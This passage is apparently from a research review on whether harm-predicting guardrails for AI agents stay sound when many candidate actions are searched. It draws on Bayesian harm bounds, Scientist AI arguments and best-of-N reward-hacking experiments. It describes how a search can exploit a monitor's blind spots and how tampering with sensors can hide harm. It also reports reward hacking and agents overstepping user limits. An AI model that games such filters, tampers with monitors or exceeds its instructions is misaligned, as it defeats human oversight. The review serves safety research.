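| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0% and 50.5% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 12.2% and 34.7% |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% and 68.1% |

For responses, the MD-Judge model had the lowest average error, at 11.4%. Most classifiers were overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. Llama-Guard's error of 68.1% was measured on a set of harmful requests, so it reflects requests that the classifier confidently labelled safe.

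Some filters classified well but were poorly calibrated. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. Llama-Guard2's calibration error was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Replacing the proposer is therefore likely to change the filter's calibration as well as its miss rate.

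These classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and classify text rather than the consequences of actions, so a current harm predictor may do better or worse. The measure is also too coarse for a filter with a strict threshold. With ten equal bins, a predicted 91% probability that a text is safe falls in the same bin as a 99.9% probability, although the implied chances of harm are 9% and 0.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples, worked better for responses. Contextual calibration, which offsets a model's bias towards one label and needs no labelled examples, worked better for requests. Temperature scaling is a crude form of shrinkage that moves every estimate towards 50%. Because it applies the same constant to all actions, it keeps their order. The action rated safest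 therefore stays the same, even if the predictor has missed its harm.

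## Do cautious Bayesian bounds on harm survive a search over many candidates?

Cautious Bayesian bounds survive the search if the harm predictor computes them exactly. One such bound takes the highest harm estimate among all the theories that still fit the evidence. It holds for every possible action, so a larger search doesn't weaken it. But a trained neural network can only approximate the bound, and the assurance that researchers have offered for trained predictors covers most queries, not all, so a search over many candidates can find the exceptions.

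### The plausible set

Bengio and six co-authors wanted to bound the harm of an action without knowing which theory of the world is correct. They presented the result in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (the "oracle paper") at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A theory here is a complete probabilistic model of the observations that also gives each action a probability of harm. The predictor starts with a prior weight for every theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

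The researchers compare the theories to a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its harm estimates, the other members can pull the result below the right member's estimate. The committee can prevent this by adopting the estimate of its most pessimistic member. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method uses only those with enough posterior probability.

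A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much is enough. Rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
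| C | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 60% |

The average estimate, weighted by posterior probability, is 1.7%. With α = 0.01, all four theories are plausible and the cautious estimate is 60%. With α = 0.05, theory D is no longer plausible and the estimate is 5%. With α = 0.1, only A and B remain, and the estimate is 0.2%. This is below the average because the rule has discarded the two theories that predict most of the harm. Taking the highest estimate is therefore cautious only if α is small.

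### The bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 covers the simpler case, in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has nonzero prior weight and no two theories are identical, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable one as data accumulate.

For each action, the predictor finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm estimate. Write w and h for that theory's posterior probability and harm estimate, and w\* and h\* for those of the true theory. Once the true theory leads,

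w\* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w\* × h\*.

The left inequality holds because the true theory is the most probable, and the right one because the chosen theory has the highest product. Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*, so the chosen theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

The point at which the true theory becomes the most probable depends on the data, not on the action, so from then on the inequality holds for every candidate, however many there are. But the proposition gives no amount of data that guarantees this point has been reached, and a designer can't observe when it has. Also, an agent that learns from its own actions doesn't produce independent data, since each result changes what it does next.

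### The bound for any data

Proposition 4.5 drops the requirement of independent data. Let δ be the failure probability that the designer will accept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time step and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest harm estimate in the plausible set.

The proof tracks W, which is one divided by the true theory's posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average. Suppose a coin is fair, and the predictor gives equal weight to that theory and to a rival theory that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. W starts at 2. After one toss, W is 2.8 for heads and 1.2 for tails, so its average is still 2.

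Ville's inequality (1939) says that a positive quantity of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So the true theory's posterior probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ times its prior weight. Otherwise, it stays above α forever. A theory with a posterior probability of at least α is always plausible, because the combined probability in the definition can't exceed one. The true theory is therefore in the plausible set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

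The proof doesn't depend on which action is being evaluated. The bound can fail only if the data are misleading about the theories, and the probability of that is the same whether the system then scores one candidate or a million. Suppose the system blocks every candidate whose cautious estimate is above 0.1%. Unless the data were misleading, every candidate that passes, including the chosen one, has a true chance of harm of at most 0.1%. This holds even if the proposer knows the true theory and deliberately picks the most dangerous candidate that passes.

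A separate guarantee for each candidate would be much weaker. If each candidate's bound failed independently with probability 1%, a search over 100 candidates would contain at least one failure 63% of the time. Under Proposition 4.5 with δ = 1%, the chance of any failure across all candidates and time steps is 1%. But when the bound fails, it may fail for many candidates at once.

The bound on harm still grows with the number of actions the system executes. The chance of at least one harm over T actions is at most δ + T × threshold, which is 3.5% for 25 actions when δ = 1% and the threshold is 0.1%.

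Searching over many candidates also does not bias the exact posterior average, but only on average over worlds drawn from the prior. Proposition 4.5 holds in the actual world, provided the prior gave that world enough weight, so it can hold even when the prior is wrong in other ways. Both results require that the selection use no information about the outcome beyond the predictor's data and its description of the action.

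### What the guarantee costs

To choose α, the designer needs to know the true theory's prior weight, which is normally unknown and may be tiny. If 1,024 theories are equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. If the prior instead halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text), the same guarantee requires an α below 10⁻³⁰².

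With an α that small, nearly every theory stays plausible until the data overwhelmingly refute it, and any one plausible theory can block an action. The researchers list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit even a very large dataset and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm.

Searching over more candidates can help the AI complete more tasks. If only 1% of harmless candidates pass the filter and the verdicts are independent, the AI completes 1% of tasks with one candidate and 95% with 300. As long as the bound is exact, the larger search doesn't raise the limit on the chosen action's harm. However, it doesn't help if one theory predicts harm from every action that would complete the task.

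The researchers also prove a weaker bound, Proposition 4.3, that needs no plausible set. The bound is the highest product of posterior probability and harm estimate across theories, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the example with 1,024 theories, a 95% guarantee requires multiplying that product by 20,480, so the bound will often exceed 100% and rule nothing out.

A better proof cannot remove the dependence on δ in general. Suppose a rival theory predicts the first observation with certainty, the true theory assigns it probability δ, and the two agree on everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior probability falls to roughly δ times its prior weight (when that weight is small) and never recovers.

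### If no theory is true

Both propositions require the true theory to be among those the predictor considers. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example of what can happen when it isn't. A coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, with equal and opposite biases. If the biases are 60% heads and 60% tails, a surplus of 12 heads makes the first theory 99% probable. A fair coin eventually produces such a surplus, and later an equally large surplus of tails, so the predictor keeps switching forever between confidence in one false theory and confidence in the other.

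*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this requirement as one limit of the bound and the need for a countable set of theories as another. If a theory contains a continuous parameter, a smooth prior gives each exact value a weight of zero, so no positive α is small enough. The post cites partial results for both problems from the statistics of parametric and misspecified models, and describes the assumptions as the next questions for research rather than as embarrassments.

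According to the post, another gap is harder to close. A proof about how a predictor is trained doesn't prevent someone from later building an agent around it, for example by adding a proposer that searches through candidates.

The cautious rule does protect against one loophole that a search might find. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the system's sensors record it. The two make the same predictions while the sensors work, so no amount of data collected in that period can separate them. They disagree about a candidate that would cause harm and also disable the sensors. If the theory about actual harm has a posterior probability of 1% and the other has 99%, the average harm estimate for that candidate is 1%, but the cautious estimate is 100%, provided α is at most 0.01. A system can therefore avoid the first act of tampering if α is small enough and the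 true theory counts tampering as harm. After tampering succeeded, the data would start to favour the wrong theory.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" that give random rewards. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the tests as toy settings where a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly.

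Each episode had 10 arms, and each arm had 10 features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features paid one point. An arm's average reward was its number of paying features, and each pull added normal noise with a variance of one. The agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. It chose arms at random but favoured those with a higher expected reward.

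If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps. The researchers set the limit at the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many episodes, which is about 4.1. Pulling an arm with a mean reward of 4 therefore makes the bandit explode almost half the time. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Before each step, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated chance of exploding was above a threshold. If no arm was left, the episode ended. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails and several thresholds. They plotted the average deaths and rewards and described the pattern as follows:

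| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, which a real system wouldn't know | Near zero at strict thresholds, high at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher up to a point, then lower at a 10% threshold because of early deaths |
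| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes higher | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes lower |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Low, even at looser thresholds | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Proposition 3.3 | Similar to Proposition 4.5 with a low α | Similar to Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

The true-theory guardrail makes no errors about the arms, so the deaths it allows at the 10% threshold come from the threshold itself. An arm with an average reward of 2 explodes on just under 2% of pulls, so it passes easily, but its chance of exploding at least once in 25 pulls is more than a third. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one within 25 pulls.

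In a separate test, the researchers let an agent pull arms at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, and compared the Proposition 4.5 estimate with the true chance of harm. The theory guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true chance at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. That figure falls below zero once α exceeds about 0.1%, so the theory then guarantees nothing. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than guaranteed.

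But that figure covers all the arms, and the good overall record came from the less dangerous ones. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, since an arm that dangerous has unusually many rewarding features, and most of the lists that fit a short run of data give it fewer. These arms are also the most rewarding, so an agent that picks the most rewarding arm that passes the guardrail will choose one whenever the guardrail wrongly lets it through.

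All the episodes had ten arms, so the results don't show how deaths would change with more candidates.

### Approximating the cautious estimate

When theories take thousands of bits to describe, there are too many for a practical system to compare one by one. Instead, it has to estimate the posterior and then find the plausible theory that assigns the highest probability to harm, repeating this for each candidate before the agent can act. The researchers suggest training neural networks for both steps, but they expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

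If the guardrail fails to find the pessimistic theory, its harm estimate is too low, and considering more candidates can become dangerous again. Suppose a task has no safe solution, and the only theory that predicts this has a posterior probability of 1%. If the guardrail draws 100 theories at random from the posterior and uses the highest harm estimate among them, it misses that theory 37% of the time. If it draws a fresh sample for each candidate, the chance that at least one of ten harmful candidates passes is 99%.

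If the guardrail draws one sample of theories for the whole task, that chance stays at 37%, because it checks all ten candidates against the same theories. This remedy works only when the same theory predicts harm from every candidate. If different theories predict harm from different candidates, a long search can find a candidate whose harm is predicted only by theories missing from the sample.

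The oracle paper leaves open how a designer should correct for a learned predictor's errors, and how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### The coordinated-error argument

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Scientist AI describes a guardrail that uses a trained predictor of harm. It limits how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, may raise the predicted log-odds of harm. A threshold of 0.69 allows any release that less than doubles the odds. The predicted probability of harm could therefore rise from 0.01% to just under 0.02%, but also from 10% to about 18%. The rule treats withholding as the safe option, so a guardrail for an agent would need a cautious default action to compare against.

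The paper also sets a system-level threshold for the whole deployment because small increases in risk can accumulate. If each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and these increases add up, 500 releases raise the log-odds by 5, which takes a 0.01% chance of harm to about 1.5%. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but it leaves open how to show that the individual limits add up to the intended total.

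Searching for useful answers could use up such a budget faster. If an average passing answer adds 0.001, 500 of them add 0.5. But if the most useful answers tend to fall just under the limit of 0.01, 500 of those add almost 5.

The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those whose guarded deployment would exceed the system-level threshold. It sorts predictors into bands with about the same training loss, so the predictors in a band are about equally far from the exact posterior. Then

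chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C,

where R is the largest dangerous share of any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards the few dangerous predictors. Researchers cannot compute either number directly in practice. They could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

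The paper illustrates R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might have to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the guardrail would have to wrongly accept all 10,000. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000. This figure is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

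In the paper's calculation, the chatbot writes one reply per turn. The paper does not cover a chatbot that writes N harmful replies per turn and sends one that the guardrail accepts, so the next table extends the calculation to that case.

| Replies per turn, N | Share of predictors that accept at least one on a given turn | Share that do so on all 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10^−20,000 |
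| 10 | 9.6% | 10^−10,195 |
| 100 | 63% | 10^−1,979 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 65% |

With 1,000 candidate replies per turn, most predictors in the band would let the whole campaign through, even though each still misjudges only 1% of replies. Their errors don't need to form a pattern, because the search picks out misjudged replies that fit the campaign.

This is an extreme case. A predictor's errors on similar replies would overlap, so 1,000 replies would not give 1,000 independent chances. The chatbot would also have to favour harmful replies on every turn, though it could do so without intending harm if its usefulness score rewarded something like how long users keep talking. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper excludes adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. But it means that an argument about how rarely a predictor's errors coincide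 can't be applied to a predictor that filters a large search.

### Can a search collect honest mistakes?

The theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The paper addresses them in a separate argument about accuracy, which assumes that as training continues, the predictor's estimates approach the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of run-time queries.

Falsely confident estimates therefore become rare. For example, Bengio and colleagues would count a predicted chance of harm below 1% as a failure if the exact posterior put the chance above 2%. The share of queries with such failures approaches zero. The researchers add that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries. They compare these queries to the untested conditions under which an established scientific theory turns out to be wrong.

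The accuracy assumption is weaker than Proposition 4.5, which covers every action, because it covers only almost every query, weighted by how often each occurs. This matters for a search because a system that scores 1,000 candidates and executes one makes 1,000 queries about harm, and the candidate it executes may be one of the exceptions.

The paper does not calculate how large the problem can get, but the N-fold ceiling on selection gives an upper limit. If 0.01% of candidates receive a falsely confident estimate, the chance that the chosen action is one of them can reach 1% with 100 independent candidates and 9.5% with 1,000. These are worst cases. If the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, the chance stays close to 0.01%.

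For a fixed proposer and a fixed N, the accuracy argument still holds in the limit. The predictor's rate of false confidence among chosen actions is at most N times its rate among all candidates, so it approaches zero if the rate among all candidates does. At any finite stage of training, though, the designer must cut the rate among all candidates tenfold to allow a search ten times as large with the same worst-case limit.

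The assumption arguably already refers to the queries that occur at run time, so a designer could apply it to the chosen actions alone. If it holds for them, the search does no damage, but the designer would then be assuming what is in doubt. The assumption is also harder to justify when the proposer learns from the predictor's outputs, because the distribution of queries then shifts towards whatever the current predictor gets wrong.

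### How the Scientist AI proposal could respond

Bengio and colleagues describe several safeguards that bear on a search over candidate actions, though they don't discuss such a search at length. One is a conservative margin. If the estimated probability of harm is usually within 0.4 percentage points of the exact posterior, a designer who wants to keep the posterior below 1% can approve only actions whose estimated probability is below 0.6%. This works well against small errors that affect most candidates, but not against rare errors larger than the margin. A search can favour the candidates with those larger errors, as happened in the engineering searches by Thind and colleagues.

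The paper also recommends abstaining when the predictor is uncertain. This protects the user if the predictor's uncertainty is high for unfamiliar candidates, but its estimates in a blind spot are confident and so don't trigger abstention. Abstaining must also end the attempt, because retrying is dangerous when a task has no safe solution.

*Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that sees one input at a time and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or acts, for a reward that may be arbitrarily bad. The paper's algorithm acts only within a trusted region where the evidence doesn't already establish harm. Its average loss per round, compared with the best policy, goes to zero over time. The proof assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards and that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A fixed proposer that always submits the best of N candidates could meet the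 second assumption if its tasks are independent draws, but one that adapts to the agent's refusals would not.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make the agent itself cautious. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very large loss is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose and little to gain from a novel scheme, so it avoids schemes that might plausibly lead to that loss. If the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over. A proposer with this kind of caution would send fewer strange candidates to the filter, where the predictor is most likely to be wrong about them.

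The Scientist AI paper also lets the surrounding system prefer the option with the lower predicted harm. Its example is a forecast that affects what it predicts, such as a published price forecast that moves the market. Several different forecasts might each come true if published, and the system may then release the one it predicts to be safest. If the same rule were applied to candidate actions, the system would choose the action rated safest instead of the most useful action that passes the filter. The earlier comparison of selection rules showed that this change helps against ordinary errors but can make a blind spot more dangerous.

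The predictor may be better protected if it reasons explicitly. It can estimate harm by proposing intermediate statements, assigning a probability to each and averaging over several such explanations. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, including across paraphrases, so fewer candidates should pass only because of their wording. This would not help if the data contained too little information about a kind of harm, because even the exact posterior might then underestimate it.

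For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest a separate estimator of the predictor's error, which would make the threshold stricter where the harm estimate is less reliable. This comes closest to solving the problem that a search creates, because a candidate with a low but unreliable harm estimate would no longer have an advantage. But the error estimator would also be a learned model, so the search would favour candidates for which both models were wrong. A designer would have to test the error estimator on actions that the full search had chosen.

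## What have experiments with AI models found as the number of candidates rises?

When a language model writes many answers and a learned scorer picks one, the chosen answer usually improves at first as the number of answers grows. If the scorer is weak, quality then falls, sometimes below that of an answer picked at random. With a better scorer, the answer chosen from thousands can still be much better than the first one written.

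Most of these experiments measured quality rather than harm. Two recent tests of guardrails for AI agents come closer to measuring harm, but in their main experiments the guardrail judges one proposed action at a time, so they don't show what happens as the number of candidates rises.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This is the same procedure as choosing the action rated safest, but with a quality score in place of a harm estimate. Researchers can study it with little computation by generating one large pool of answers and sampling from it to simulate any smaller N.

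Researchers usually measure the strength of the selection by the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary answers. The usual formula is the bound given earlier for best-of-N selection:

selection strength = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below the chosen one. For a single answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

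The formula is exact if every answer has a negligible probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that it is otherwise only an upper bound, correcting earlier papers that treated it as exact. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million, this limit is about 0.02 for N = 100 and about 2 for N = 1,000.

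Long answers are rarely identical to one another, so the formula works well for them. When an agent often proposes the same action, the formula can greatly overestimate the divergence, as in the earlier example where the true divergence never exceeded ln 2.

The same paper shows that the scorer rates the chosen answer above a fresh single answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 91% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100. A scorer that gave every answer a different random number would produce the same percentages, so they don't show whether the chosen answer is actually better.

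### Early experiments with a stand-in for truth

To check whether the chosen answers are really better, researchers need a second, more trustworthy judgement of each one. Human judgements are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote answers, a small scorer picked one, and the researchers treated the gold model's score as the truth.

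The gold score rose and then fell as N grew. If d is the square root of the selection strength, and zero is the average gold score without selection, the results fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

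The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where selection is four times as strong. Because selection strength grows with the logarithm of N, the number of answers needed to reach that point depends heavily on where the peak falls. A gold score that peaks at N = 10 returns to the unselected average at about N = 740, while one that peaks at N = 100 returns to it at about N = 5.2 million.

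Larger scorers reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance.

The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A six-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were already better. But both peaked at almost the same selection strength, and the gap between the small scorer's rating and the gold score was nearly the same for both. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who plans to upgrade the proposer, but the evidence covers only two model sizes. It also contrasts with Iyengar's finding that software tests passed far more of a stronger model's wrong programs.

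Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to extremal failure, in which strong selection favours answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. They think ordinary noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the scorer's own rating even before the peak.

The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a learned scorer. If the small scorers learned one of its errors, both would rate the same bad answers highly and the result would look like a success. The researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

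### Accuracy with up to 8,192 answers

A later study, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), avoided this weakness by using questions with known answers. The researchers generated about 20,000 answers to each question and simulated searches among up to 8,192 of them. They tested four language models with roughly three to seven billion parameters, and four reward models. The questions included grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder mathematics problems from MATH.

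The table shows how much accuracy changed when the system chose among 8,192 answers instead of giving a single one. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest. The changes are relative, so −12% would lower an accuracy of 50% to 44%.

| Questions and language model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
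| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3% | +15% | +42% | +22% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −5% | +5% | +20% | +8% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

When OASST, the weakest scorer, was used to pick answers to GSM8K questions, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. With 8,192 candidates, accuracy was lower than with no search. On MATH, OASST's effect on the two Phi-3 models was small enough to be due to chance, but it clearly hurt Mistral-7B's performance.

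The other three scorers raised accuracy in every row. The smaller Llama-RM beat ArmoRM on MATH with all three language models, so a larger scorer wasn't always better. The tests on college-level mathematics and chemistry had only about 100 questions each, so the results were too noisy to show whether OASST helped or hurt.

Even where accuracy had improved by N = 8,192, it might have been higher at a smaller N. In some combinations, accuracy did keep rising. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers in those cases were more like the ones the scorer had learned from.

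They also prove a limit on how much damage a scorer's errors can do. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. Choosing among N answers can make any answer at most N times as likely, for the same reason that it can multiply the harmful share by at most N. The mean squared error on the chosen answers is therefore at most Nε², and their average error is at most ε√N. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most 0.1 for N = 100. For N = 10,000 the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible error on that scale.

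A larger N also makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer. In the guarantee Huang and colleagues prove, the loss from lacking a good answer shrinks roughly as 1/N. Balancing the two effects gives a best N proportional to ε^(−2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so reducing the scorer's error to a tenth makes the best N only about 4.6 times as large. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as ε√N, so a better proof couldn't remove this growth in general.

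### Is there a single best N?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, N, grows. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a designer could increase N until quality began to drop, and stop there.

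The theorem as printed covers any bounded measure of true quality, which appears to be too general. Suppose an answer is correct if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. Then

accuracy = 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

Accuracy is 40% for N = 1, 61% for N = 3, 5% for N = 50 and 63% for N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The example is contrived, but it meets the theorem's stated conditions. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A designer who doesn't know whether it does can't infer the results of a large search from a few small ones.

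The decline in true quality, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as the winner's curse, requires a scorer that is unusually unreliable among the highest-scoring answers. Noise alone would only make the chosen answer's score too high.

Their first experiment built in that fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. As N grew, the true quality of the selected answer rose and then fell, even when the fault affected only the top 5% of answers. In that case, a gentler selection rule, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, began to beat best-of-N by about 10% at around N = 50. The timing makes sense because the best of N falls in the faulty region with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 40% for N = 10 and 92% for N = 50.

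In the second experiment, the researchers took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and used an established reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained small scorers, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With some scorers, true quality showed the familiar rise and then fall as the number of candidates grew. Khalaf and colleagues also consider a scorer that conflicts with true quality throughout, in which case the best policy is to ignore it and pick an answer at random.

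The scorers that caused a clear decline in these studies were all small by the standards of 2026. The experiments show that the decline is real, but a designer can't infer from them the number of candidates at which it would begin for a much stronger scorer.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Scoring a finished answer is easier than predicting what an action will do. An action may cause harm many steps later. For example, a user may ask an agent to keep all software changes inside an isolated environment, but the agent eventually changes the installation used by the whole computer. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called Vanguard to anticipate such harm. At each step, Vanguard reads the user's instruction and the record so far, writes a short forecast of where the task is heading, and uses all of this to decide whether to block the agent.

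The training data consisted of 75,180 examples from simulated tasks. Training rewarded a forecast partly for matching what happened next and partly for leading to a correct safety decision. The researchers tested Vanguard on four sets of risky tasks, which included malicious requests, harmful instructions hidden in files, and plans that went wrong without malice.

On average, the unsafe outcome occurred in 39.7% of cases with no guardrail, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. On the one set that also included harmless tasks, agents completed 68% of them, both with Vanguard and with no guardrail.

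The forecasts contributed to this result. On three of the test sets, the average rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.2% with forecasts and 12.3% without them. When the researchers gave Vanguard a true summary of what happened next, the rate was still 5.2%. Better forecasting alone would remove less than a third of the remaining failures, and the rest seem to occur because Vanguard misjudges outcomes even when told what will happen. A more cautious version cut the rate to 3.4%, but agents then completed only 46% of the harmless tasks.

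Comparing 7.1% with 39.7% suggests that Vanguard missed about 18% of the cases that would otherwise have ended badly. On a task with no safe solution, ten attempts could raise the risk of a miss from 18% to 86% if Vanguard's errors were independent across attempts, or leave it at 18% if they were fully shared. The results don't show which case is closer. Xiong and colleagues also cite SafePred, an earlier guardrail that predicts future risks for agents operating a computer.

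*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) measured physical outcomes in a simulator. A language model steered a car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead from a written description of the scene. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, estimated how close the car would come to a crash if ReGuard allowed the proposed action and then took over the steering. If the proposed action seemed to make a crash unavoidable, ReGuard substituted its own.

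When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version given the car's exact position instead of a description failed in 13.2%.

ReGuard mostly erred by approving unsafe actions. It wrongly flagged 1% of the actions after which it could keep the car safe, but approved 44% of those after which it couldn't. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated its ability to recover.

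The optimizer's curse may have contributed. ReGuard learned the value of an action partly from the highest value it assigned to any possible next action, and noise tends to inflate that maximum even with only three steering choices. It was trained with a method based on double Q-learning, which is designed to reduce this bias, but the researchers don't say how much remained.

The driving experiments also suggest that a filter cannot always abstain safely. A simpler guardrail that just stopped the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the agent ended the simulation. A real car moving at speed would still need steering. Adding a separately trained recovery driver hardly helped, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late.

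In another test, ReGuard kept a shopping agent within budget from seven of eight starting carts. The same small model without the safety training did so from five, but eight cases are too few to show a reliable difference.

Neither study's main experiments vary how many actions the agent proposes at each step. Of the earlier studies, Wachi and colleagues varied N but judged harm with a text classifier. Zhao and colleagues counted actual policy violations, but they compared only stopping after a refusal with continuing. None of these four studies both varies the number of candidate actions and counts the harm that the chosen actions cause.

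### From quality scores to harm estimates

Some best-of-N results, such as the selection-strength formula and the ε√N limit on the average error, also apply to harm because they don't depend on what the score means. For rare harms, the N-fold ceiling is more useful than the error limit. Suppose 0.1% of actions are harmful and the predictor gives every action an estimate of zero. Its mean squared error is 0.001, so for N = 10 the error limit allows a risk of up to 10%, while the N-fold ceiling allows only 1%.

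As N increased, OASST's ratings of the chosen answers kept rising while the answers' accuracy fell. Similarly, a harm predictor's lowest estimates could keep falling while the chosen actions became more dangerous. The experiments with quality scorers can't tell us the N at which this might happen, because it varied with the scorer, the language model and the questions.

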